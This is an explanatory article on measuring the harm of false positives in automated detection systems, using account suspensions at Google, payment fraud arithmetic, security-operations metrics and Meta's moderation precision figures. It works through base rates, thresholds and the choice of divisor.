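# How to measure the harm done by AI false positives

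## What a false positive is when software acts on it

A false positive is a case that a detection system wrongly flags as bad, for example as an attack, a fraud or a breach of the rules. Companies and governments increasingly let software act on its own flags. It locks accounts, cuts computers off from a network, removes posts, declines payments and stops benefits, sometimes for people who have done nothing wrong. Measuring the harm means counting these people and finding out how much the mistake harms them and everyone around them. Some of the systems learn from data and others apply fixed rules, but their error rates are calculated the same way.

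On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account on X. He had opened the account a few years earlier, but Google claimed that a bot had created it or used it alongside several others, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Dunnagan had been trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's app for coding with AI agents, and many developers concluded that he had lost the account for using Google's AI. Google restored it within a day. The company called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that it had nothing to do with AI usage and that the systems that watch for hijacked accounts had produced a false positive (Sharma, *A Google account ban just went viral*, 2026).

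IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Dunnagan thought the trigger was his activating a gift trial on an account that had sat unused for some time. Neither leaving an account unused nor activating a trial is an offence, but a dormant account that suddenly redeems a free offer could look much the same whether its owner or a thief is using it, and the software can judge only by that activity.

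### False alarms and wrongful actions

For most of the history of computer security, a detector that misfired produced an alert, which an analyst opened, saw was nothing and closed. This is a false alarm, and it wastes the analyst's time. When the software acts without waiting for the analyst, the harm falls instead on the person or system it acts against. A wrongful action is anything the software does to them because of the false positive, such as locking an account, removing a file, declining a payment or freezing funds.

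The two need separate counts because one false positive can lead to very different actions. Stripe, a payments company that sells fraud detection, notes in *Payment fraud detection* that a system may decline a suspicious payment, ask the customer for further proof of identity, or send the payment to a person for review. Google's main remedy after the Dunnagan affair was meant to make suspensions easier to undo. The company said it would use text message verification much more widely so that people could clear up a suspension "in seconds", in the words of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This doesn't stop the detector from making mistakes, but it turns a lockout of days into a nuisance, at least for people who still have the phone number. Google also said it was working to reduce the number of false positives, but progress on one would not show up in a measure of the other.

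A harsh penalty can also make a correct flag look like a false positive. Antigravity's terms allow Google to suspend people who route their login through certain outside coding tools. If Google catches someone doing that, the flag is correct even if the penalty is too harsh. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that new terms limit the penalty to losing access to Antigravity, after users had feared losing their whole Google account. This protects rule-breakers from excessive punishment, but it doesn't help someone like Dunnagan, who had broken no rule when a different system locked him out. His case is easier to classify than many because the company itself called it an error, while in other cases people disagree about what counts as one.

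### The four outcomes

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions about cases is correct when it acts against a bad case or leaves an innocent one alone. It can also make two kinds of error: acting against an innocent case, which is a false positive, and letting a bad one through, which is a missed case (statisticians call it a false negative).

A hypothetical payment system handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It blocks 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the legitimate ones.

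| | System blocks | System lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

People usually describe such a system's quality by dividing one cell or total of this table by another, and the choice of divisor can greatly change how good the system looks.

The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the system acts against, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. It is the chance that an honest customer's payment will be declined. *Precision* is the share of the system's actions that were correct, here 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. It is the chance that a declined payment is fraudulent. Of every twelve customers whose payment this system declines, about eleven are honest. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are actually bad, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The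 system has no control over it, at least in the short run.

Organizations also like to quote overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. When nearly every case is innocent, this mostly measures how many innocent cases there were. In the example, the system decided 989,910 payments correctly, an accuracy of 99%. A system that blocked nothing would let all 1,000 frauds through but get the other 999,000 payments right, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

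Stripe's page uses the same two rates, 0.1% fraud and 1% of legitimate payments wrongly blocked, and concludes that such a system blocks ten times as many legitimate customers as fraudulent ones. That ratio assumes the system catches every fraud. If it catches 90%, the ratio is a little over eleven to one. Stripe sells a product meant to improve these numbers, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

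The same arithmetic applies to Google's assurance that its false positives are rare. If few accounts are wrongly suspended, the false positive rate is low, but precision could still be poor because wrongful suspensions could be a large share of all suspensions. A low rate can also affect many people. Wrongly suspending one account in a million would lock out a thousand people for every billion accounts.

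### The threshold

The share of fraud the system catches (90%) and the share of legitimate payments it blocks (1%) depend partly on a choice. Most modern detectors give each case a score, and somebody sets a threshold above which the system acts. Suppose the operator of the payment system raises the threshold until it blocks only 70% of the fraud and 0.2% of the legitimate payments. Correct blocks fall from 900 to 700, wrongful blocks fall from 9,990 to 1,998, and precision rises from 8.3% to about 26%. The system now lets through 7,992 more legitimate payments and 200 more frauds, or about forty legitimate payments for each extra fraud. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fraud and a wrongful block each do.

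No setting eliminates both missed fraud and false positives. A system that blocks everyone catches every fraud but wrongs every honest customer, while one that blocks no one wrongs no customers but catches no fraud. Between these extremes, a better detector catches more fraud at the same false positive rate. Because any system can reach a 100% detection rate by blocking everyone, that rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold.

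### Why rare offences make for imprecise systems

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so it can collapse while the detector stays exactly as it was. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of bad cases the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that the system correctly acts against. The denominator adds the share that it wrongly acts against. When *b* is tiny, (1 − *b*) is almost 1, so the wrongful share is close to *f* and much larger than the correct share unless *f* is tiny too. Here is the payment system again, still catching 90% of fraud and blocking 1% of legitimate payments, with only the amount of fraud changed.

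| Fraudulent payments per 1,000,000 | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of wronged customers hardly changes between the second row and the last, but the fraud that was supposed to justify blocking them disappears. A fraud team that succeeds in driving criminals away will therefore see its precision fall, even though the software hasn't changed. A detector that performed well on a batch of suspicious cases will also do far worse when a company uses it on all its customers, because the base rate of fraud is much lower among them than in the batch.

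Stefan Axelsson brought this point into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. He introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that 1% of them far outnumber 99% of the sick.

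He then imagines a small office network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and it suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. So 20 records in a million are related to an attack. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on just one harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, which most people would still think low, about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

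Axelsson chose these inputs himself because good figures on attempted intrusions were scarce. Modern networks are very different from his, but the formula still applies. His numbers show how strict the requirement becomes when attacks are rare. He found that several detectors with published test results missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand, although a few came close. His practical rule was to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to find, not with the huge number of false alarms that could have happened.

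Axelsson worried that the security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. When software acts on alarms automatically, no officer is there to grow sceptical, and it keeps locking accounts by mistake however many false alarms there have been. At the one-in-1,000 rate, Axelsson's office gets about 100 false alarms a day, counting each group of ten records as one event. If each false alarm locked somebody's account, his two dozen users would each lose access about four times a day on average, while the system stopped two intrusions.

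### Who bears the harm

The first person harmed is the one the system acts against, and the harm depends on how much else relies on what the system takes away. A Google account can hold someone's email, photographs and documents, and the means of resetting passwords elsewhere. Ed Andersen, another developer, complained during the same weekend that paying for fried chicken with his phone had led Google to freeze his payments account. He wrote that the freeze stopped his advertising income, which in turn removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays its creators. Sharma does not report whether Google judged the freeze an error, but the consequences would be the same either way. Restoring an account does not always undo the harm. TechSpot mentions users on X who said their files and emails were missing when they got back in, though Google says it does not delete data immediately after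 a ban.

A false positive can also harm people who depend on the target. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, suspended the account of Railway, a company on whose platform other developers run their software. In *Incident Report*, Railway's own account, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write that the suspension was incorrect and that the outage eventually spread to all of its customers' workloads, including those that did not run on Google's machines. Hale (2026) reports in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway was a major customer of Google Cloud. Even so, a tally of wrongly suspended accounts would count Railway only once and leave out the developers who lost service with it. InfoQ (2026) adds that the suspension was part of an automated action affecting many accounts and that Google had given no public explanation. Without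 one, outsiders cannot tell whether a detector misjudged Railway or something else went wrong, so the case is firm evidence about how harm spreads but weaker evidence about false positives in the strict sense.

Somebody also has to repair the error. Railway's staff had to restore its platform, and one customer described making an emergency move to Azure, Microsoft's rival service. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly promised that Dunnagan's case would be fixed. Sharma points out that most users in the same position have only the appeal form.

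The mistake also harms the organization that made it, though the organization's financial records often don't connect the harm to the error. Stripe observes that a customer whose card fails at the checkout often doesn't try again. After Dunnagan's post, several developers said they would keep Google's AI tools away from their main accounts. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again, although, according to Google, its models had played no part in the mistake.

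## Why organizations count speed and savings but not wrongful actions

### What security teams measure

Financial records seldom link a loss to the error that caused it, so nobody will know how many wrongful actions occurred unless someone counts them. There is little sign that computer security teams commonly do this, though surveys regularly ask them what they measure.

These teams work in security operations centres (SOCs), which watch an organization's networks, sort through alerts and respond to attacks. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys them every year. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports results from 444 people working in security operations, about 150 of whom answered the questions on metrics. For the tenth year running, the most common metric was the number of incidents handled, which 70% cited. Organizations also use it more often than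 any other metric to set a SOC's budget.

The most popular measure is volume, ahead of speed and savings, but Crowley thinks little of it. A rising count could mean that a SOC is getting better at finding attacks or just that it is being attacked more. Crowley would rather see teams measure the time from detection to containment (cutting off a suspect account, device or address), how thoroughly they removed the attacker, and how many incidents were avoidable. These measures would be better, but a SOC could score well on all of them while locking out innocent staff every day. Some SOCs may count wrongful containments, but the survey shows that this is not the leading metric, and Crowley doesn't propose it as a replacement.

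*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) looks at how buyers judge AI analysts, software that investigates alerts much as a junior employee would. It draws on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells such software. The most popular measure was improved time to respond (61%), followed by round-the-clock coverage (52%) and a lighter load of false positives on human reviewers (46%). This last measure tracks the reviewers' time rather than the software's errors. If the software wrongly locks an account and closes the case without asking anyone, no reviewer sees the mistake and the load goes down.

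This would matter less if a person always made the final decision. For 44% of respondents, the AI recommends an action and a human carries it out, and another 13% use it only to read and sort alerts. But 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and another 13% also allow medium-risk ones. Nobody in the survey gives it full autonomy.

Most buyers check the software's judgement in some way: 57% have a person review every verdict before closing the case, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 32% test the software on cases whose answers they already know. Some use several methods. Only 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. Among buyers already using AI, just 4% don't measure how often it agrees with an experienced analyst, and 30% put agreement at 90% or higher.

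This is evidence that security teams do not ignore errors, but agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high even when most flags are wrong. If 5 alerts in 100 are attacks, and the software flags those 5 along with 10 harmless ones, it agrees with a perfect analyst on 90 of the 100 alerts, yet two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

Tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) have a similar gap. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied ways of evaluating agents. Technical measures, such as task success, accuracy or response time, appeared in 83% of them. Human-centred measures, such as users' trust or satisfaction, appeared in 30%, as did economic measures, including savings of time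 and money.

Another 53% of the papers included some measure of safety. That category covers failure rates, so it would probably include studies of wrongful actions. But a paper could also qualify by measuring robustness to attack, regulatory compliance or how well the system explains itself, so the share that counted actions against the wrong people is likely much smaller. These are also research papers, and companies may test their systems differently in private.

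### Where the savings figure comes from

Claims that AI saves money in security often rest on IBM's yearly study of data breaches. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (IBM, 2026) reports that the average breach cost $4.99 million and that organizations using AI and automation extensively paid $1.93 million less than those using none. According to IBM's press release (2026), the data come from 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

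If the same software also locks out innocent employees, the cost of those lockouts should be subtracted from the $1.93 million, and it almost certainly isn't. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) groups costs under four headings: detecting and escalating the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards, and lost business. It counts disruption only under lost business, as revenue lost to system downtime. If a company shuts down its own servers to stop a real intruder, that downtime would presumably be included, but downtime caused by a false positive would not, because the study covers only breached organizations and only events directly relevant to the breach.

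The 2026 edition seems to work the same way. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, describe similar cost categories, and neither mentions one for disruption that the defence itself causes. IBM's article for executives, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), says the savings figure "deserves attention in the C-suite" but doesn't mention such a category either.

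Even the gross saving is uncertain, because it is a difference between two averages, and IBM warned in 2025 that its sampling was not scientific and that margins of error should not be applied to the results. In that edition, the gap was $1.9 million between heavy users of AI and non-users, and $1.57 million between organizations with little or no shortage of security staff and those with a severe one. Companies that can afford a lot of AI can probably also afford to hire, so some of the saving credited to AI may be due to better staffing.

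The saving is also per breach, so a company with a one-in-ten chance of a breach in a given year could expect to save about $193,000 a year, if the figure held for it. Wrongful actions would harm the company every week, whether or not a breach occurred.

### Nobody reports the mistake

Companies find out about missed fraud because the victim complains. The cardholder disputes the payment, the bank that issued the card files a claim, and the retailer's bank takes the money back from the retailer. This process is called a chargeback. SEON's *False Declines*, an essay from a company that sells fraud prevention, points out that each chargeback comes with a fee, a case number and an accounting entry, whereas a legitimate customer whom the system turns away leaves no trace.

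A payment system can easily log every decline, but it can't log whether the customer was honest, because honest customers rarely get in touch to say so. They usually use another card or shop elsewhere. SEON reports, without giving a source, that 47% of merchants think they wrongly decline up to 5% of legitimate orders. Even if the figure is right, it isn't very informative, because a merchant with 100,000 legitimate orders a month could be declining 5,000 of them or hardly any.

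SEON's remedy is to record which rule caused each decline and then contact a sample of the people affected. It mistakenly calls the share who turn out to be good customers the false positive rate. That share is a percentage of declines, not of all honest customers, so it equals 100% minus precision. The advice is still sound, and a company could follow it without buying anything.

The number of people who complain depends on how easy complaining is and whether it works. Noah Dunnagan's lockout became known as a false positive because his screenshot spread and a Google employee took up the case. A company that counts only the errors people successfully contest can reduce its count by making the appeal form harder to find.

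### Blocking a case hides how it would have ended

Even a company that wants to know often can't tell afterwards whether an action was wrongful. When it declines a payment, for example, there is no later chargeback or delivered order to show whether the payment was fraudulent.

The hypothetical payment system described earlier blocks 900 frauds and 9,990 legitimate payments and misses 100 frauds. Its operator will learn about the missed frauds through chargebacks but will hear almost nothing about the 10,890 blocked payments. If it assumes that every block stopped a fraud, it will report catching 10,890 frauds out of 10,990, or 99%, when the true figure is 90%. It will also count the value of the blocked legitimate payments as money saved, and each additional legitimate payment it blocks will raise both figures.

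Security teams have a version of this problem. If software cuts a laptop off from the network and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack. Here the evidence usually survives on the laptop and in its logs, where an analyst can examine it. But a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average in Kohgadai's survey, and the average organization already leaves 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. A team that can't investigate all its open alerts is unlikely to spend an hour on one that the software has already handled.

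A payments operator can recover the missing evidence by random release, letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. Some of these will be fraudulent, and the loss shows up in the accounts straight away.

### Other people bear much of the cost

Several parties can decline a card payment, and the one that does isn't always the one that loses most. If the issuing bank wrongly declines a $200 order, it loses its fee on that payment, perhaps a few dollars. If the customer gives up, the shop loses the whole sale and, according to SEON, often the customer too.

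Banks do face some consequences for wrongly blocking payments. SEON reports that a third of financial institutions have lost between 2% and 5% of their customers over failed payments, although payments fail for many reasons besides suspected fraud. A bank can also see in its own data when a customer stops using a card, while a shop has no comparable signal when someone never comes back.

The same split exists inside a single organization. When a SOC wrongly isolates a salesperson's laptop, the security team records a fast containment, while the sales department loses an afternoon of work. In retail, according to SEON, neither the team that stops fraud nor the team that attracts customers is responsible for counting wrongly declined customers.

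Security teams that track false positives may do so for their own benefit. Security Magazine's *A new way to think about metrics in security operations* recommends reducing the false positive rate because a high rate leads to alert fatigue, missed threats and burnout. Those are good reasons, but they all concern the analysts. Once software handles alerts by itself, analysts are less tired, and security teams lose much of their motive for measuring false positives just as the mistakes start to affect other people.

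### The penalties are for missed cases

Visa penalizes retailers, and the banks that process their payments, when too many of those payments are reported as fraud or disputed. It divides the total number of fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled payments, according to *Visa’s Updated VAMP Program*, a guide from Forter, another seller of fraud prevention. The limit for retailers was 2.2% until the spring of 2026, according to *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud* by Checkout.com, a payment processor. Under rules that Visa (2025) published, it fell to 1.5% on 1 April 2026 in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, for retailers with at least 1,500 reports and disputes. Retailers that repeatedly exceed the limit pay $8 for each report or dispute, according to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

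A wrongly declined payment never settles, so it appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio. Suppose a retailer has 200,000 settled payments a month and 4,000 fraud reports and disputes, each about a different payment. Its ratio of reports and disputes to settled payments is 2%, which was acceptable under the old limit but is excessive under the new one, and the fees could come to $32,000 a month. The retailer tightens its fraud filter, which now stops 1,500 of the bad payments along with 15,000 good ones. The ratio falls to 2,500 out of 183,500, or about 1.4%, and the retailer no longer faces the fees. The 15,000 good payments it declined affect the ratio only by slightly reducing the denominator.

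A sensible retailer would notice losing that many sales, but a smaller loss spread over months is much harder to spot than a fee with a date and an amount. SEON says fraud rules keep getting stricter because "tightening is the change nobody gets blamed for". Visa has good reason to penalize fraud, which harms cardholders and banks as well as the shop that let it through. But its programme charges for missed fraud and not for wrongly declined purchases, so a manager who answers for the ratio will favour stricter rules.

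### The case for counting speed first

Organizations also have good reasons to emphasize speed. A missed attack can be ruinous, and attacks are often fast. Kohgadai cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move on from the first computer they compromise, and 27 seconds in the quickest case. The average alert in the Prophet survey waits 55 minutes before anyone picks it up, and the investigation takes another 75. An intruder can be deep in the network before a person reaches a conclusion, and Microsoft gives the same reason for containing suspect accounts and devices by default. Missed alerts are also common. In the survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

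All this is a strong argument for acting before a human has checked, but it isn't a reason to skip counting the mistakes afterwards. If anything, a team that acts on less evidence has more reason to count them.

Some of the evidence for speed is also weaker than it looks. SecureWorld reports that in IBM's 2026 study, breaches contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million, and it attributes almost all of the difference to speed. The study can't establish that, because bigger and messier breaches probably take longer to contain and cost more anyway. The figures are also little help in judging the value of containment in seconds. The average breach lasted 247 days, and 183 of those passed before the organization identified it. Locking accounts faster after an alert doesn't help with an attack that raised no alert.

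Speed is easier to measure than wrongful actions, because time to respond needs only two timestamps, while deciding that an action was wrongful needs someone to look into it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that organizations drift towards measures they can easily present as numbers to people who aren't security specialists. He strongly criticizes many of these, particularly targets for closing tickets quickly, which push analysts to dismiss alerts as false positives. But according to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, he considers timely detection and response the only metric that shows a security operations centre (SOC) is working.

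He means response to real attacks, and he concedes that this is tricky to measure because few should get in, so he suggests staging mock attacks. An average over every action the software takes is far easier to produce, but false positives can make it look better. Suppose a SOC takes 60 minutes to contain each of 10 real attacks, and its software also locks 90 innocent accounts, each within a minute of the alert. The average response time is then under 7 minutes, but it would be an hour without the wrongful locks.

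Counting false positives can also distort behaviour. Expel, which runs security operations for other companies, warns in *How can SOC performance metrics be misleading?* that if the false positive rate becomes the main measure, analysts will grow too cautious about declaring a threat and will miss real attacks. It also says that a focus on time to respond makes them rush. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* deals with both dangers by reading accuracy and time to detect together. Speed alone would not show that a fast SOC that is often wrong may be able to wait for a little more information before raising an alert, or that an accurate but slow one may be able to raise alerts sooner.

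Some organizations already count at least some of their errors. Meta has published estimates of how often its content moderation gets things wrong. Security teams that have a person review every AI verdict before closing a case could count wrongful actions by recording only which verdicts the reviewer overturned after the software had acted.

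## Deciding what counts as an error and what to divide it by

A team that records which automatic actions people later overturn still has to decide which reversals count as errors. Imagine a firm with 10,000 employees whose security software takes 5,000 automatic actions a year: 4,000 account locks and 1,000 device isolations, which cut a computer off from the network. Last year staff reversed 300 of these actions, or 6%, but the error rate may be different because staff had several reasons for reversing them.

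| Why staff reversed the action | Actions |
|---|---|
| The software misread the facts | 120 |
| The software misapplied a rule | 30 |
| The activity was unusual but authorized | 75 |
| The target was right but the action too broad | 30 |
| Staff reversed a correct action as a courtesy | 45 |
| Total | 300 |

### Which reversals are errors

The 120 misread cases are the clearest errors, and any sensible definition includes them. In one, an employee's hotel sent its internet traffic through a server in Singapore, so the software recorded her login as coming from there and locked her account as stolen. A definition that includes only these cases gives an error rate of 2.4%, and a company selling the software would probably prefer it.

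In 30 cases the software identified the activity correctly but misapplied the firm's rule. The firm bans copying customer records to portable drives, except for the encrypted drives it issues to its auditors, and the software locked out an auditor who was using one of those. Someone may have forgotten to enter the exemption, so the vendor can fairly say that the software worked as configured. But if the firm leaves these cases out, it will overlook the mistakes that are easiest to fix, since one line of configuration might prevent them all. Including them makes the count less stable, because two reviewers can read the same rule differently.

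The 75 authorized cases are harder to classify. The firm had hired outside testers to look for weaknesses in its website. They probed it as an intruder would, and the software locked their accounts for two days. Perhaps no detector could have told the difference from the activity alone, but the testers had permission and the firm paid them to sit idle, so this was a wrongful action. In a drill meant to test whether the software reacts, however, a lock is the result the firm wants, and counting it as an error would push the team to make the software less sensitive to real intruders. The firm therefore left drills out of the 75. It kept the cases where the software locks out administrators who move thousands of files at night, because excluding all authorized activity would hide most of the harm to its own IT staff.

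In another 30 cases the software chose the right target but did too much to it. In one, it found malicious software on a shared warehouse computer and cut off the whole machine when blocking one program would have been enough, so twenty people couldn't print delivery labels. The flag was correct, so this is not a false positive, and counting it as one would send engineers to fix a detector that works. Leaving it out would ignore the harm to those twenty people. The firm can count such cases separately, as excessive actions.

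Instagram's rules routinely produce excessive actions. According to Meta's *Content actioned* (2024), Instagram removes a whole post if one photo in it breaks the rules and counts this as one removal, whereas Facebook can remove only the offending photos. If an Instagram user loses nine harmless photos along with one that breaks the rules, the statistics therefore show one correct removal.

The last 45 reversals were courtesies. For example, an employee had installed a banned file-sharing program, and the help desk unlocked his account early because he had a deadline. If the firm counts courtesies as errors, help desk staff will learn that each one makes the figures worse. Meta similarly lets some users clear a penalty by completing a short exercise, and it has lifted more than two million strikes (marks against an account) this way, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter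 2025*. None of those required a finding that the penalty was a mistake. But an organization that leaves courtesies out of its error count can relabel an embarrassing error as a courtesy, so the person who records the reason for a reversal shouldn't be the one responsible for the software.

A rule can also change after it has been applied. In late 2020 Meta clarified its policy on adult nudity and restored some posts it had already removed. This changed the restoration figures it had published for the previous quarter, as Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records. If each action is judged by the rule in force at the time, a reform doesn't turn past actions into errors, but actions that correctly applied a bad rule never count as errors either.

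The misread facts, misapplied rules and authorized activity add up to 225 wrongful actions, or 4.5%. Depending on the definition, the firm could have reported anything from 2.4% to 6% without changing the software. It should therefore write the definition down before anyone sorts the cases.

### Actions, people and hours

The 225 wrongful actions affected only 140 employees, because the software kept locking out the same travelling sales staff. Those employees lost 900 hours of access in total. The help desk cleared 200 of the actions in an average of half an hour each, or 100 hours. The other 25 happened at weekends or needed a specialist, and they averaged 32 hours each, or 800 hours.

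Suppose a software update prevents 100 of the quick ones. The number of wrongful actions falls by 44%, but the hours lost fall by only about 6%. A firm should count actions to learn how well its detector works, but hours lost are a better measure of how much harm the detector does. The firm can calculate them by recording when each lock began and ended. To measure harm, it also needs the number of people affected, since 140 employees each losing a morning is a different problem from one employee losing a month.

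Even what counts as one item can vary. If Facebook removes a post with four photos, Meta counts five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post, but it would count the same post on Instagram as one. Meta bases its count of wrongful removals on its count of removals, so the same mistake probably adds five to Facebook's total and one to Instagram's. In 2018 Meta also revised its method so that a post with a single photo would count as one action instead of two, and it later found that its logging system had applied the new method incorrectly for three quarters.

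### One set of mistakes, three figures

Meta publishes several figures about the same mistakes, and they show how much the divisor matters. In the third quarter of 2025, people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of all this content. It puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, reports that Meta also estimated the number of wrongful removals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

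If 10% of Facebook's removals were wrong and those mistakes numbered 36.5 million, Facebook removed about 365 million items. On Instagram, 16.2 million mistakes at a 13% error rate imply about 125 million removals. Together, the two platforms removed roughly 490 million items, of which 52.7 million were mistakes. Meta doesn't give an exact total for all content, but if the total was 200 billion pieces, Meta removed about 0.25% of them and wrongly removed about 0.026%, or one piece in 3,800.

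| Wrongful removals as a share of | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| All content (assuming 200 billion pieces) | 1 in 3,800 |
| Meta's users (3.54 billion) | at most 1 in 67 |
| Removed content | 1 in 9 |
| No divisor | 52.7 million in the quarter |

The total in the row for users comes from Social Media Today, a trade publication, and the calculation treats each wrongful removal as affecting a different person. If some people had several removals, the share of users affected would be lower. But many users never post, so the risk for those who do could be higher.

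Nearly all content is innocent, so the share of all content that Meta acts against by mistake is very close to the false positive rate. It is a poor measure of Meta's judgement, because if people uploaded enough extra holiday photos to double the total and Meta made exactly the same mistakes, the share would halve.

The count of 52.7 million wrongful removals in a quarter comes to about 570,000 a day. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* page lists the volume of removals, precision and the number of false positives together, so readers can check them against one another.

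### How Meta gets its figures

Meta estimates precision from samples of the content it has acted against, rather than from complaints. People label each sampled item again as violating Meta's policies or not, and the share they label as violating is the estimate. It has a 95% confidence range because it comes from a sample. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree.

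This method catches misread facts and misapplied rules. It misses rules that are too strict, because the labellers apply Meta's own policies, and misunderstandings that the labellers share with the original reviewers. The labels also change when reviewers' training changes. Meta attributed much of a rise in its estimates of nudity, violence and bullying in the third quarter of 2025 to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labelled samples. Those estimates measure how often people see such content, but precision also depends on labels, so a similar change could affect it too.

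Meta estimates the number of wrongful removals by multiplying the share of removals that were wrong by the number of removals for each type of violation, then adding up the results (*False Positive Volume*, 2025). Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts and other items for violence and incitement, so an overall error rate mostly reflects spam.

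Suppose Facebook removes 300 million pieces of content as spam with 95% precision and 8 million posts for violence with 70% precision. It has wrongly removed 15 million of the first and 2.4 million of the second, and its overall precision is 94.4%. Applying that average to the posts removed for violence would give about 450,000 wrongful removals, less than a fifth of the true number. Meta's method avoids this when a category has enough samples. Otherwise, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, so errors in small categories could still be hidden by an average.

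### What the figures leave out

These figures leave out suspended accounts. Meta defines the false positive count as a number of content items, and states on a separate page about counting that the enforcement report has no metrics on accounts, except those disabled as fake on Facebook. When Meta disables an account, everything in it becomes inaccessible, but Meta counts only the items that it reviewed and explicitly acted on. If someone wrongly loses an account holding ten years of photographs, the total might rise by one or not at all. This is a large gap, given that Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI has been deleting accounts by mistake.

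The count of actions also excludes posts that Meta stops before they appear, which would add millions a day, mostly spam and fake accounts. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those blocks were wrong. The false positive count covers removals, so it apparently leaves out harmless pictures that Meta hides behind a warning screen. Even among removals, Meta says its precision figure covers only "the majority of enforcement actions" under its main rules and that it is working to include the rest.

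### Comparing one period with another

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content, partly because it was making too many mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats that estimate. This implies precision of 80% to 90%, so the later figure of more than 90% on Facebook looks like an improvement.

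It may well be one, but the two figures have different divisors. The December estimate excluded Meta's action against large-scale spam attacks, while the newer method includes spam. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Meta has identified the link, it can remove all the posts, so one correct decision counts as 10 million correct removals. If Meta made a million other removals that month and 200,000 were wrong, precision would be 80% without the attack and 98% with it. Facebook removes enough spam to have such an effect. Its spam removals stood at 730 million at the end of 2024, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

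Meta also reported halving its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025, after switching off some of its less accurate systems and raising the thresholds of others. Social Media Today objects that a company removing far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. This is a good objection, so the number of mistakes should be reported alongside precision, the share of removals that are correct. If removals halve and precision stays the same, mistakes also halve, even though Meta is no more accurate. Higher precision would mean that its removals had become more accurate, although it may be missing more harmful posts.

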